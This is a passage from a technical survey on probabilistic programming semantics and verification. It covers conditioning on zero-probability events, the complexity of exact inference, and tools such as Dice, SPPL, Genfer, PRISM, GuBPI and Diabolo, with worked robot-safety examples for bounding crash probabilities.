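The 2017 theory did not cover recursive programs such as Program B, which calls itself. In 2019, Matthijs Vákár, Ohad Kammar and Sam Staton added an order to quasi-Borel spaces, in which one value lies below another if it is a less finished version of the same computation. A recursive program's meaning is the limit of its unfinished versions. Program B's crash probability is 0 if it is allowed no attempts, 0.01 with one, 0.0149 with two and about 0.0173 with three, and the limit is 1/51. The limit also gives the right answer when an equation has several solutions. For a robot that always retries, the equation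 for the crash probability is p = p, which is true of any number. Every unfinished version has a crash probability of 0, so the limit is 0.

### Conditioning on an event of probability zero

When a program draws a real number, any particular value has probability 0. Conditioning on an exact sensor reading would mean dividing 0 by 0. Most languages therefore use densities as weights instead, and densities, unlike probabilities, have units.

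A program in *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (Jacobs, 2021) draws a person's height from a normal distribution with mean 1.7 metres and standard deviation 0.5. With probability one half, it also observes a reading of 2.0 metres from an instrument with an error of 0.1. Anglican computed an average height of about 1.81 metres, but when Jacobs rewrote the program in centimetres, the average fell to about 170 centimetres.

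The density of the reading is about 0.66 in metres, so runs with a reading get a weight of 0.66 and runs without one get a weight of 1. Runs with a reading therefore make up 40% of the total. In centimetres the density is 0.0066, and their share falls below 1%. Neither version has a bug, and the engine works as intended. Jacobs notes that the s-finite and quasi-Borel semantics use the same arithmetic. Each version of the program has a definite meaning, but that meaning isn't the conditional probability its author probably had in mind.

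Programs without branches can go wrong too. Another of Jacobs's programs draws two sound levels on a logarithmic scale, conditions on their being equal, and computes the expected energy. Doing the same calculation on the energy scale changes the answer by a factor of about 270,000.

*Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) gives an example that is more worrying for safety, recast here in terms of sensors. Suppose a working sensor gives readings spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a broken one gets stuck at 0 or 1 with equal probability. Half of all sensors are broken, and a given sensor reads exactly 1. A program that weights the working case by its density, 1, and the broken case by its probability, 0.5, calculates a one-third probability that the sensor is broken. The correct probability is 1, because a working sensor has probability 0 of reading exactly 1.

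Jacobs fixes this by observing an interval instead of a point and letting its width shrink to zero. The engine does this with symbolic weights of the form $r\varepsilon^n$, where ε stands for an infinitely small number. Each exact observation multiplies the weight by the density, a width and ε. When the engine adds weights, it keeps only those with the lowest power of ε. In the height example, runs without a reading have weight 1 and runs with one have weight 0.66ε, so only the runs without a reading count. The average is 1.7 metres, or 170 centimetres. Programs that always make the same number of observations, with fixed widths, give the same answers as before.

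However, the programmer has to choose the interval widths, and they can affect the result. If one branch observes a height and the other a weight, making the weight interval 1,000 times wider makes that branch count 1,000 times more.

Saad objects that such limits do not define a probability distribution. Let the events $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ shrink to an event E of probability 0, and suppose that the limits of $P(A \mid E_n)$ formed a distribution over all events A. Under this distribution, E would have probability 0, since $P(E \mid E_n) = 0$ for every n. But each $E_k$ would have probability 1, because it contains all the later events, so their limit E would also have probability 1, which is a contradiction. The proof is correct, but it seems less damaging in practice than it sounds, because the limits can still match a proper distribution on the ordinary intervals that people ask about. The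 limits' dependence on the chosen widths is a bigger problem.

Saad's alternative is disintegration. The programmer specifies one function t that gives the observation z = t(s) for every trace s. The meaning of conditioning is then a whole family of posteriors, one for each possible z, that satisfies

$$\mu(A) = \int \mu(A \mid z)\, \mu_Z(dz), \qquad \mu(\{s : t(s) = z\} \mid z) = 1 \text{ for almost every } z.$$

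Here $\mu$ is the prior over traces and $\mu_Z$ is the distribution of observations it implies. Averaging the posteriors over $\mu_Z$ must give the prior, and each posterior may include only traces that produce its observation. For example, if x is a standard normal variable and the program observes that x² = 4, the posterior assigns probability 1/2 to each of 2 and −2. Weighting by density instead gives every run a weight of 0.

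Saad's theory covers loops, branches and mixtures of discrete and continuous values, but no programming language has been built on it yet. It excludes Jacobs's program that observes either a height or a weight, because no single function t describes what that program observes. It does not determine the posterior for any single reading that has probability 0, because it constrains only how the posterior behaves across readings.

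For a safety model, the simplest option is probably an interval of ordinary width, which Jacobs also supports. Real instruments display a limited number of digits, so a reading of 2.00 metres means something between 1.995 and 2.005. That interval has a positive probability, and the average height is 1.702 metres whichever unit the programmer uses. If the suspicious sensor also displays two decimal places, the chance that it is broken is 99%. However, the probability of an interval usually takes longer to compute than a density.

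### Machine-checked semantics

Definitions this delicate are good candidates for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Much of the groundwork already exists in one such assistant, Isabelle. In *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL*, Sato (2026) notes that Isabelle's standard library includes measure theory, a way to treat programs as functions from inputs to probability measures, and a proof that the order of independent draws doesn't matter. Sato builds on this library to check privacy guarantees for algorithms that add continuous random noise. Michikazu Hirata, Yasuhiko Minamide and Sato have also formalised quasi-Borel spaces in Isabelle, and *Probabilistic relations for modelling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty* (2023) combines another semantics with automated theorem proving.

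In 2023, Reynald Affeldt, Cyril Cohen and Ayumu Saito formalised s-finite kernels in Rocq (formerly Coq) and used them to define a small language with sampling, scoring and normalisation. Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, also contains s-finite kernels. Sato describes SampCert, a Lean library for verified privacy software, as limited to discrete distributions.

Researchers have formalised most of the necessary mathematics in proof assistants, but no widely used language, such as Pyro or Gen, seems to have a complete machine-checked semantics. Even a complete semantics would describe only the source code, so a verified compiler would still have to connect it to the software that runs.

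### What would a soundness theorem state?

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim. Suppose that it takes a program P, a set U of bad outcomes and a cap b. Its soundness theorem would be that, for every program in a stated language,

$$\text{the verifier accepts } (P, U, b) \;\Longrightarrow\; 0 < Z < \infty \;\text{ and }\; \frac{[\![P]\!](U)}{Z} \le b.$$

The condition on Z rules out programs like the astronomer's, which have no posterior to bound. The verifier can check the inequality without computing the fraction exactly, using an upper bound on the mass of the bad outcomes and a lower bound on the mass of the rest. Interval traces, which replace each random number with a range, can provide both bounds. If the world model describes a set of distributions, the inequality must hold for every member of the set.

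What the theorem guarantees depends on the semantics behind it. In *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs*, Batz, Katoen and colleagues (2025) divide by the probability that a run never violates an observation, and they include runs that never stop. For the robot that may freeze in the road, this gives a crash probability of 0.01/1 = 0.01, whereas dividing by the probability of the finished runs gives 0.01/0.51, or nearly 0.02. If the crash probability may be at most 0.015, a sound verifier built on the first definition could accept the robot, but one built on the second would have to reject it. Similarly, a sound verifier that weights by density could certify one average height for Jacobs's program in metres and a different one in centimetres.

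A verifier that uses random samples cannot satisfy the theorem as written, because an unlucky sample may lead it to accept a false claim. Its theorem would instead bound the probability of accepting a false claim by a stated δ.

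## Which programs can be solved exactly, and what do they give up?

The most direct way to build a sound verifier is to compute the posterior exactly and compare it with the cap. This works for Program A and for some programs with hundreds of thousands of parameters. It can't work for every program, so each exact tool either restricts which programs people can write or sometimes fails to return an answer.

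### The limits on exact inference

The oldest results concern Bayesian networks, where each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on a few other variables, called its parents. Program A is a network of three variables, with `ice` as the parent of `warning` and `collide`.

In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that a network can encode the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any combination of true and false values makes a given logical formula true. A program can do the same by flipping a fair coin for each variable and then evaluating the formula. The formula is satisfiable if and only if it has a positive probability of being true. Nobody knows a fast algorithm that solves every case of this problem, and most computer scientists believe there isn't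 one.

Cooper's theorem is about the worst case, and many networks are much easier. The main measure of difficulty is treewidth, which is roughly the number of variables an algorithm must consider together. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, note that the running time of a standard algorithm grows exponentially with treewidth but only linearly with the size of the network. A chain of 1,000 roads, where ice on each depends only on the road before, has a treewidth of 1. A 30-by-30 grid of streets that depend on their neighbours has a treewidth of at least 30, and the standard algorithm would need tables with over a billion entries. Kwisthout and colleagues also prove that, if satisfiability takes exponential time, no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of large treewidth in polynomial time,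 though particular networks may have some other structure that helps.

Settling for an approximate answer doesn't remove the problem. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that it is NP-hard to approximate a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 0.5. (An error of 0.5 is easy to achieve by always answering 0.5.) According to Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, their proof needs only one observed variable and at most three parents per variable. A short program shows why approximation can be so hard:

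```
x1, ..., xn = n fair coin flips
sat = formula(x1, ..., xn)
fluke = flip(1 / 4^n)
observe(sat or fluke)
return sat
```

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the posterior probability of `sat` is 0. If at least one of the 2ⁿ combinations satisfies it, `sat` has a prior probability of at least 1/2ⁿ, which is far greater than the probability of the fluke. Its posterior probability is therefore at least 1/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ), or almost 1. Even an estimate with an error of 0.4 would tell these cases apart and so solve the puzzle.

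The theorem applies to conditional probabilities. If a program has no observations, simulation can estimate any probability to within a fixed absolute error, using a number of runs that doesn't depend on the program's size. With observations, simple rejection needs more runs as the observations become less likely, and the `observe` line above may succeed only about once in 2ⁿ runs. But even without observations, an estimate that may be off by 0.01 is little use for a crash probability of one in a million. Kwisthout notes that approximating a probability to within a fixed factor is NP-hard even in this case, because the answer would reveal whether the probability is 0.

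*An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) gives an efficient method for networks without extreme conditional probabilities, provided there are few observations. The relevant measure is the ratio between the highest and lowest probability that each value of a variable can have, depending on the variable's parents. In Program A, the largest ratio is 10, because the probability of a collision is 0.1 on ice and 0.01 on a dry road. But a single hard rule, such as that a robot with a dead battery never moves, makes the ratio infinite. Most realistic world models would contain many hard rules, so the method seems to apply to few of them.

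These theorems are about how long inference takes, but when a program observes real numbers, the posterior may exist and still be impossible to compute in any amount of time. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) begins with a construction in which a program flips a coin, then draws a random fraction after heads and a uniform real number after tails. A uniform real number is irrational with probability 1, so the exact number reveals how the coin landed. But an algorithm can read only finitely many digits before it answers, and any finite string of digits is compatible with both heads and tails.

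The posterior in this example jumps wildly between neighbouring numbers, but Ackerman and colleagues prove that smooth posteriors can also be uncomputable. They construct two random variables that a computer can sample to any accuracy, and whose conditional distribution varies smoothly with the observed value. An algorithm that computed this distribution could also determine which programs eventually stop, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

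Cases where the posterior is computable include discrete data, data with a computable conditional density, and measurements with independent noise that has a bounded, computable density. A realistic sensor model should usually fall into one of these cases, though the calculation could still take impractically long.

### Compiling Program A to a decision diagram

*Scaling Exact Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (Holtzen, Van den Broeck and Millstein, 2020) introduced Dice, a language for programs with finitely many possible runs. Dice allows true-or-false values, bounded integers, functions, branches, and observations anywhere in the program. It forbids recursion, random real numbers, and loops without a fixed limit. Program A is therefore allowed, but Program B is allowed only with a cap on the number of attempts.

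Dice first gives every coin flip in the program its own true-or-false variable. Program A has five, because the code contains separate flips for icy and dry roads:

| Variable | Meaning if true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | The road is icy | 0.2 |
| f₂ | The sensor would warn on ice | 0.8 |
| f₃ | The sensor would warn on a dry road | 0.1 |
| f₄ | The robot would collide on ice | 0.1 |
| f₅ | The robot would collide on a dry road | 0.01 |

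Dice then turns the program into two logical formulas. The formula γ is true when the observation holds, and φ is true when the program returns true:

$$\gamma = (f_1 \wedge f_2) \vee (\neg f_1 \wedge f_3), \qquad \varphi = (f_1 \wedge f_4) \vee (\neg f_1 \wedge f_5).$$

A weighted model count (WMC) is the total probability of all the combinations that make a formula true. The posterior probability of a collision is

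$$P(\text{collide} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{\text{WMC}(\varphi \wedge \gamma)}{\text{WMC}(\gamma)}.$$

Dice represents each formula as a binary decision diagram, a flowchart that checks one variable at a time and ends in "true" or "false". This avoids listing all 32 combinations of the five variables. The diagram for φ ∧ γ, in which a collision follows a warning, has five nodes. The branches omitted below all end in "false" and contribute 0.

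```
f1: icy?                  0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0168
├─ yes → f2: warning?     0.8 × 0.1  = 0.08
│        └─ yes → f4: collision?       0.1
└─ no  → f3: warning?     0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
         └─ yes → f5: collision?       0.01
```

Dice works upwards from the ends of the branches. At each node, it averages the values of the two branches, weighted by the probability of that flip. The result at the top is 0.0168. The diagram for γ needs only the first three variables and gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. Dividing 0.0168 by 0.24 gives 0.07, which matches the table of traces in the first section. Holtzen and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the correct posterior for every Dice program.

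The diagram saves little work here, but it saves much more when different runs lead to the same situation. Suppose a robot passes 50 roads, and ice on each depends only on whether the previous road is icy. There are about 10¹⁵ combinations of icy and dry roads, but a diagram for whether the last road is icy needs only 99 nodes, because all the routes to "road 30 is icy", for example, share the rest of the diagram.

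The largest network that Holtzen and colleagues tested, Munin, is a medical model with about 810,000 parameters and more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible paths. Dice compiled it into a diagram with about 11,000 nodes and calculated the probability of one outcome in 1.9 seconds. Calculating the probabilities of all the variables took Dice 67 minutes, compared with 3.5 seconds for a specialised Bayesian network tool. Dice is not guaranteed to be fast on other programs. Its functions let a short program describe an enormous model, which makes exact inference PSPACE-hard, and so probably harder than for Bayesian networks. There seems to be no way to tell whether a given world model will compile except by trying.

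The method also works when some probabilities are unknown. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) uses the same kind of diagram but leaves those probabilities to be filled in later.

### Exact answers with real numbers and unlimited counts

*SPPL* (Saad, Rinard and Mansinghka, 2020) presents a language that handles continuous variables as well as discrete ones. It represents a distribution as a graph of sums and products. A sum chooses between cases with given probabilities, and a product combines independent variables. In Program A, the top of the graph is a sum with weights of 0.2 for ice and 0.8 for a dry road. Each case is a product of a warning and a collision, which are independent once the state of the road is known.

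Conditioning on the warning changes the weights to 2/3 and 1/3 and produces a graph of the same kind. The collision probability is then 2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.01 = 0.07. A user can run further queries on the new graph without repeating the conditioning, which would help a verifier that has to check several specifications against the same data.

SPPL doesn't allow loops without a fixed limit, and it can't calculate a new variable from two random ones, such as a distance from a random speed and a random time. A random quantity that sets the parameters of another distribution must have finitely many possible values. This rules out the election poll from the first section, where a continuous vote share sets the probability of each voter's answer. The programmer could limit the share to, say, 100 possible values, but the answer would then be exact only for the altered model.

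Within these limits, SPPL can be very fast. One of its benchmarks is a process that switches between two hidden states over 100 time steps and produces two noisy measurements at each step. SPPL analysed ten datasets in 74 seconds. It also calculated the probabilities of rare events, some as unlikely as three in 100 million, in under 2 milliseconds each. A sampler's estimate for the rarest of them hadn't converged by the end of the test.

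PSI and Hakaru take a more ambitious approach. They use computer algebra, which manipulates formulas as a mathematician would, and they accept many more programs. For the poll, such a system has to simplify

$$P(\text{win} \mid \text{poll}) = \frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} s^{51}(1-s)^{49}\,ds}{\int_{0}^{1} s^{51}(1-s)^{49}\,ds} \approx 0.58.$$

These integrals are easy because they involve only polynomials. Many others have no closed form, or have one that the software may not find, and PSI then returns an expression with unsolved integrals. That expression may be correct, but a verifier can't compare it with a cap.

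PSI's speed is also hard to predict. When Saad and colleagues ran it on one model of a clinical trial, it took between 3 and 470 seconds, depending on the data. It took about three minutes per dataset on a three-step version of the switching process and ran out of memory on the 100-step version. Holtzen and colleagues found that PSI couldn't solve a network with 509 parameters within two hours, whereas Dice took 25 milliseconds. Saad and colleagues also report that Hakaru crashed or gave wrong or incomplete answers on several of PSI's benchmarks, and that it lacked the arrays needed to handle dozens of observations. The teams that ran these comparisons all had a competing tool and used problems that suit it. SPPL, for example, can't express 7 of the 21 benchmarks in PSI's own collection.

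Some models contain counts with no upper limit, such as the number of animals in a forest. Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2023), in *Exact Bayesian Inference on Discrete Models via Probability Generating Functions*, handle these with a tool called Genfer. A generating function packs a whole distribution into one formula by using each probability as the coefficient of a power of x:

$$G(x) = P(X=0) + P(X=1)\,x + P(X=2)\,x^2 + \cdots$$

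Their introductory example is a population whose size X follows a Poisson distribution with mean 20. A biologist spots each animal with probability 0.1 and sees two. Genfer would proceed as follows:

1. The generating function for the population is $e^{20(x-1)}$, although the distribution has infinitely many possible values.
2. Including the number of animals seen, tracked by a second variable y, changes it to $e^{2x(y+9)-20}$.
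3. Observing two animals means keeping only the term with y², which is $2x^2y^2e^{18x-20}$.
4. Setting x and y to 1 adds up the remaining probabilities and gives Z = 2e⁻², or about 0.27.
5. Dividing by Z gives $x^2y^2e^{18(x-1)}$.

The result is the two animals the biologist has seen plus a Poisson-distributed number of others, with mean 18.

Genfer allows branches and some continuous priors. It doesn't allow loops, multiplying or comparing two variables, or observing real numbers. It also can't directly check whether a continuous variable exceeds a threshold, so the poll program needs rewriting. It can draw the winner first with a fair coin, then draw the vote share from the matching half of the range. The prior is the same, but an auditor would have to confirm that.

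Genfer's running time grows polynomially with the total of the observed counts and exponentially with the number of program variables, so reusing variables helps by keeping that number small. Genfer solved a model of coal-mining accidents with 111 data points more accurately and in less time than the sampling methods it was compared with. By default, Genfer and Dice use ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds. Both can use exact fractions instead, but this is slower. In Genfer's hardest comparison, a clinical trial, using exact fractions raised the time from 150 seconds to 1,117. PSI did not finish that problem within an hour.

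### Loops and model checking

None of these tools can solve Program B as written, even though the program is simple. Its loop may run forever, but only three situations ever arise: the robot is still trying, has crashed, or has delivered. For any program whose variables have finitely many possible values, we can likewise list every combination of current line and variable values. These combinations are the program's states, and together with the probabilities of moving between them, they form a Markov chain.

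PRISM and Storm are probabilistic model checkers, which calculate the probability of reaching a given kind of state in such a chain. These probabilities satisfy one linear equation per state. For Program B, only p = 0.01 + 0.49p needs solving.

We can handle observations by adding a "rejected" state. In Program A, a run moves to this state if the sensor stays silent. Dividing the probability of reaching the end with a collision by the probability of reaching the end at all gives 0.07 again.

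Model checkers can also leave an AI system's decisions unspecified. The chain then becomes a Markov decision process, and the checker finds the highest probability of a collision under any policy. For Program A's road, before any warning, that probability is 0.028, which results from always crossing. If the cap were 0.03, the verifier could certify the robot without any information about how it decides. This is a big advantage when the AI system is too complicated to analyse, though many useful systems would fail such a strict test.

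The number of states limits which programs can be solved exactly. Thirty yes-or-no variables can produce over a billion states. PRISM can store large models compactly as decision diagrams, but only when the models have enough repeated structure.

For large models, solving the equations directly is often too slow, so model checkers have traditionally used value iteration. It starts with a crash probability of 0 and repeatedly puts the latest estimate into the right-hand side of the equation. For Program B, the estimates are the probabilities of a crash within one attempt, two attempts and so on, and they approach 1/51. The method usually stops when an update changes the estimate by less than a threshold, such as one in a million.

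A tiny change between updates doesn't mean the estimate is close to the true probability. Suppose that each second a patrol robot has a one in 10 million chance of crashing, an equal chance of finishing its patrol, and otherwise carries on. The probability that it eventually crashes is 1/2. The first update raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0000001. This change is below the checker's stopping threshold, so the checker stops and reports a crash probability of almost zero. If the threshold applies to the relative change instead, the checker continues for about 900,000 updates but still stops at 0.083. Both estimates are too low, which is dangerous in a safety proof because it understates the risk.

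In 2014, Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege proposed a fix called interval iteration. It adds a second sequence of estimates that starts at 1 and decreases, and it stops only when the upper and lower estimates are close together. For the patrol robot, bringing the gap below one in a million takes about 69 million updates. The true probability always lies between the two estimates, so stopping early would still give guaranteed bounds.

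The upper sequence can get stuck at its starting value of 1. If a robot freezes forever, the equation for its crash probability is just p = p, which 1 satisfies. The checker therefore first finds the states from which a crash is impossible and sets their probability to 0. When an AI system makes decisions, the checker also has to merge groups of states in which the system could circle forever. Christel Baier and colleagues extended the method in 2017 and implemented it in PRISM. Anyone auditing a model checker's result still needs to know which method produced it.

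This form of model checking doesn't work if a loop changes a variable that can grow without limit, such as a count of deliveries. Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, report that exact inference for such programs requires the user to supply a template for an invariant, a formula that holds every time the loop repeats. They argue that finding the right template is the hard part, since the user must already understand the program's distribution. Their own method, published in 2025, automatically computes guaranteed bounds instead of exact answers.

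| Programs allowed | Tools | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Finite choices, loops with a fixed limit | Dice | Exact, but may take exponential time |
| Some continuous variables, parameters with finitely many values | SPPL | Exact, but the graph may be too large |
| Unlimited counts and some continuous priors, no loops | Genfer | Exact, but slow with many variables |
| Most formulas, including continuous ones | PSI, Hakaru | Exact if the software finds a usable formula |
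| Finitely many states, any loops | PRISM, Storm | Exact from solving the equations, guaranteed bound from interval iteration |
| Universal languages | Church, Gen | No exact method for all programs, guaranteed bounds for some |

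## How far can a posterior be bounded when it cannot be computed exactly?

If a verifier proves that a robot's crash probability lies between 0.012 and 0.017, the robot meets a limit of 0.02 even though the exact probability is unknown. Several tools compute guaranteed bounds like these for programs that exact solvers reject, including programs that combine loops with continuous random variables. The bounds may still be too wide to show whether the robot meets the limit, or may take hours to compute.

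### Running a program on intervals

Raven Beutner, Luke Ong and Fabian Zaiser built one such tool, GuBPI, for *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*. A trace is made up of random numbers between 0 and 1, and GuBPI splits the range of each number into intervals. Taking one interval for each number gives a box of traces.

Suppose that a road's slipperiness x is uniform between 0 and 1, and that the ice sensor warns with probability x and has just warned. How likely is x to exceed one half? Each run has weight x, and a short integral gives the exact answer, 0.75. Four boxes give bounds without any integration:

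| Range of x | Weight | Smallest possible mass | Largest possible mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

Each box's mass is at least its width, 0.25, times the smallest weight in it, and at most its width times the largest. The slippery half of the range has a mass between 0.3125 and 0.4375, and the other half between 0.0625 and 0.1875.

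These masses still need normalising. Let m be the mass of the outcomes in question and m′ the mass of all the others. The posterior probability is m/(m + m′), which rises with m and falls with m′. If m lies between ℓ and u, and m′ between ℓ′ and u′, then

$$\frac{\ell}{\ell + u'} \;\le\; P(U \mid \text{data}) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u + \ell'}.$$

For the slippery road, the bounds are 0.3125/0.5 = 0.625 and 0.4375/0.5 = 0.875. With 100 boxes they narrow to 0.745 and 0.755.

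A program with more random choices needs boxes with more sides. Take the lost pedestrian, whose step counter reads 1.1 km on arriving home. GuBPI's method handles one box of this program as follows:

1. The first random number lies between 0.09 and 0.11. The program multiplies it by 3, so the pedestrian starts between 0.27 and 0.33 km from home.
2. The next step is between 0.19 and 0.21 km long. The number that sets its direction lies between 0 and 0.5, which means away from home. The pedestrian is now 0.46 to 0.54 km away.
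3. The step after that is between 0.69 and 0.71 km, and its direction number lies between 0.5 and 1, which means towards home. Every pedestrian in the box therefore gets home.
4. The total distance is between 0.88 and 0.92 km. At those distances, the density of a 1.1 km reading is between 0.35 and 0.79, and this density is the weight.
5. The volume of the box is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5, or two millionths. The box therefore adds between 0.7 and 1.6 millionths to the mass of starting points between 0.27 and 0.33 km.

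To bound the mass of a set U, GuBPI adds up the boxes. The lower total includes only boxes whose results certainly lie in U, and the upper total includes every box whose results might:

$$\sum_{\text{result}(t) \subseteq U} \text{vol}(t)\,\min \text{weight}(t) \;\le\; [\![P]\!](U) \;\le\; \sum_{\text{result}(t) \cap U \neq \emptyset} \text{vol}(t)\,\sup \text{weight}(t).$$

Some walks take more steps than any computer can follow. After a set depth, GuBPI stops following the walk and assumes only that the rest adds between zero and infinitely many kilometres. This loose assumption is still useful because a pedestrian who has already covered 1.6 km must finish with at least 1.6 km, and at those distances the density of a 1.1 km reading is at most 0.000015. The infinitely many long walks therefore add almost nothing to the upper total.

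The soundness theorems hold for every program in the language. The lower total never exceeds the true mass if no two boxes overlap, and the upper total never falls below it if the boxes cover all traces except perhaps a set of probability 0.

The completeness theorem is that some choice of boxes brings both totals within any chosen distance ε of the true mass. It requires more of the program:

- The program must stop with probability 1.
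- Its built-in functions must be continuous within each of a sequence of boxes, and boxes must be able to fill the set of inputs that leads to any given range of outputs, up to a set of volume zero.
- It may use each random number at most once in any one branch condition, weight or returned value.

The last condition is there because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as if it could take a different value. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.5, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −0.1 and 0.1, although the true value is always 0. Narrower boxes shrink this range, but it still includes positive and negative numbers, so interval arithmetic cannot determine whether x − x is positive.

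Even with the completeness theorem, the upper total may need infinitely many boxes. If a program's weights are unbounded, any finite set of boxes that covers all traces includes one with an infinite upper bound on its weight. GuBPI's summaries often avoid this problem in practice. The theorem also gives no estimate of how many boxes a given precision requires.

### The lost pedestrian

GuBPI took 84 minutes to bound the posterior over the pedestrian's starting point. The bounds were tight enough to prove that the output of Pyro's Hamiltonian Monte Carlo engine was wrong, while Anglican's output lay within them.

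Pyro took about an hour to draw its 10,000 incorrect samples. Beutner and colleagues also tried simulation-based calibration, which generates artificial data from known values and checks whether the engine's posteriors are consistent with them. The test was still inconclusive after 32 hours, and they estimated that a proper run would take more than 300 hours.

Zaiser and colleagues later reported the cause. Pyro's implementation seems to rely on every run making the same number of random choices. This assumption was undocumented, and it doesn't hold for a walk with a random number of steps.

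Guaranteed bounds can be wrong if the software that computes them has a bug. Beutner and colleagues compared GuBPI with an older tool on 18 queries about programs without observations. GuBPI took between 0.2 and 124 seconds per query and usually gave narrower intervals. In at least three cases the two tools' intervals did not overlap, so at least one had to be wrong. A simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI.

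The experiments also showed that some programs in PSI's own collection change the posterior by cutting a loop off after a fixed number of passes so that an exact solver can handle it. In one of them, the cut-off at 10 passes creates a spike at 10 that the original program doesn't have. GuBPI bounded three of these programs with their loops intact, in 21 to 192 seconds. An engineer who caps the number of attempts in Program B to make it fit Dice should therefore check how much probability the cap removes.

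GuBPI fails on models with many random choices. If it splits each number's range into 10 intervals, a program with 20 random numbers has 10²⁰ boxes. For a mixture of two bell curves, going from one dimension to two raised its running time from 39 seconds to 4 hours, while the calibration test went from 1 hour to 1.5. Each branch can also double the number of paths, and GuBPI could not finish some programs that have no loops. It is far from able to handle a world model of a whole road network. Beutner and colleagues recommend it mainly for testing inference software, and for recursive programs where someone needs a guaranteed answer.

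### Accounting for unfinished runs

If a program's variables are all whole numbers, bounding the posterior doesn't require boxes. Diabolo, a tool by Zaiser and colleagues, follows each loop for a fixed number of passes and computes the exact probability of each result reached by then. The remaining probability is the residual mass.

The first section bounded Program B's crash probability in the same way for ten attempts. In general, the robot has crashed within n attempts with probability 0.01(1 − 0.49ⁿ)/0.51, and it is still trying with probability 0.49ⁿ. The bounds on the crash probability p are therefore

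$$\frac{0.01\,(1 - 0.49^n)}{0.51} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{0.01\,(1 - 0.49^n)}{0.51} + 0.49^n.$$

Five attempts give an interval from about 0.0191 to 0.0473, and ten attempts give 0.0196 to 0.0204. If the cap is 0.02, both intervals contain it, so neither is enough to determine whether the robot is safe. The eleventh attempt lowers the upper bound to 0.01999, so the verifier can accept.

Zaiser and colleagues prove that these bounds converge to the true probability if the program stops with probability 1. If the robot freezes instead of retrying, the residual mass stays at 0.49, and the interval stays at 0.01 to 0.50 however long the tool runs.

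Observations make the bounds wider. Zaiser and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle by the mathematician Elchanan Mossel: someone throws a fair die until a 6 comes up, and every throw is even. How many throws did it take on average? Most people answer 3, as if the die had only the faces 2, 4 and 6. The correct answer is 1.5, because a long series is likely to include an odd number, so seeing none is evidence that the series was short. In an online poll, only 27% got it right.

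After two throws, the possibilities are:

| Situation | Probability |
|---|---|
| An odd number has come up (rejected) | 2/3 |
| Finished on the first throw | 1/6 |
| Finished on the second throw | 1/18 |
| Still throwing | 1/9 |

The normalising constant Z is therefore between 2/9 and 1/3. Zaiser and colleagues divide the largest possible mass by the smallest possible Z, which gives an upper bound of 5/4 on the posterior probability of finishing on the first throw. This bound is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The formula from the slippery road example avoids combining extremes that cannot occur together, and gives an interval from 1/2 to 5/6, which contains the true value of 2/3.

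The same formula shows why rare evidence causes so much trouble. Let F be the total mass of finished runs that match the data, and r the residual mass. Both bounds then have the denominator F + r, and the width of the interval is

$$\frac{r}{F + r}.$$

Without observations, F + r is 1, so the interval's width equals the residual mass. But suppose Program B's robot sends back a log that only one finished run in 10,000 would produce, whether or not the robot crashed. After ten attempts, r is still 0.0008, because every unfinished run might match the log, but F is only 0.0001. The interval for the crash probability therefore widens from 0.0196–0.0204 to about 0.002–0.89.

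Following the loop for 13 more attempts restores the lost precision. This takes almost no extra work in Program B, but if each attempt doubled the number of situations to track, the work would grow more than 8,000-fold. Realistic evidence can also be much rarer than one in 10,000. A hundred independent sensor warnings, each as likely as the one in Program A, have a joint probability of about 10⁻⁶². The tool would have to reduce the residual mass well below that, or prove that the unfinished runs also have tiny weights, as GuBPI does for long walks.

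Diabolo is much faster than GuBPI on programs that both can handle. On three small examples, it produced the same bounds 120 to 200,000 times as fast, and it bounded the die puzzle in less than a thousandth of a second, while GuBPI took 156 seconds. However, Diabolo can't handle continuous random numbers, negative numbers or multiplication of variables, except through elaborate encodings in some cases.

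### Bounding an average

Residual mass can't put an upper limit on the average number of throws. After two throws, one ninth of the probability is unaccounted for, and the tool has not ruled out that those runs could last a billion throws. The same problem arises when a specification caps an expected cost or delay.

Diabolo's other method overestimates the whole distribution. It looks for a contraction invariant, a distribution ν that is at least as large everywhere as the one at the start of the loop, and that shrinks by some factor c below 1 with each pass. The mass that ever passes through the loop is then at most

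$$\nu + c\,\nu + c^2\nu + \cdots = \frac{\nu}{1 - c}.$$

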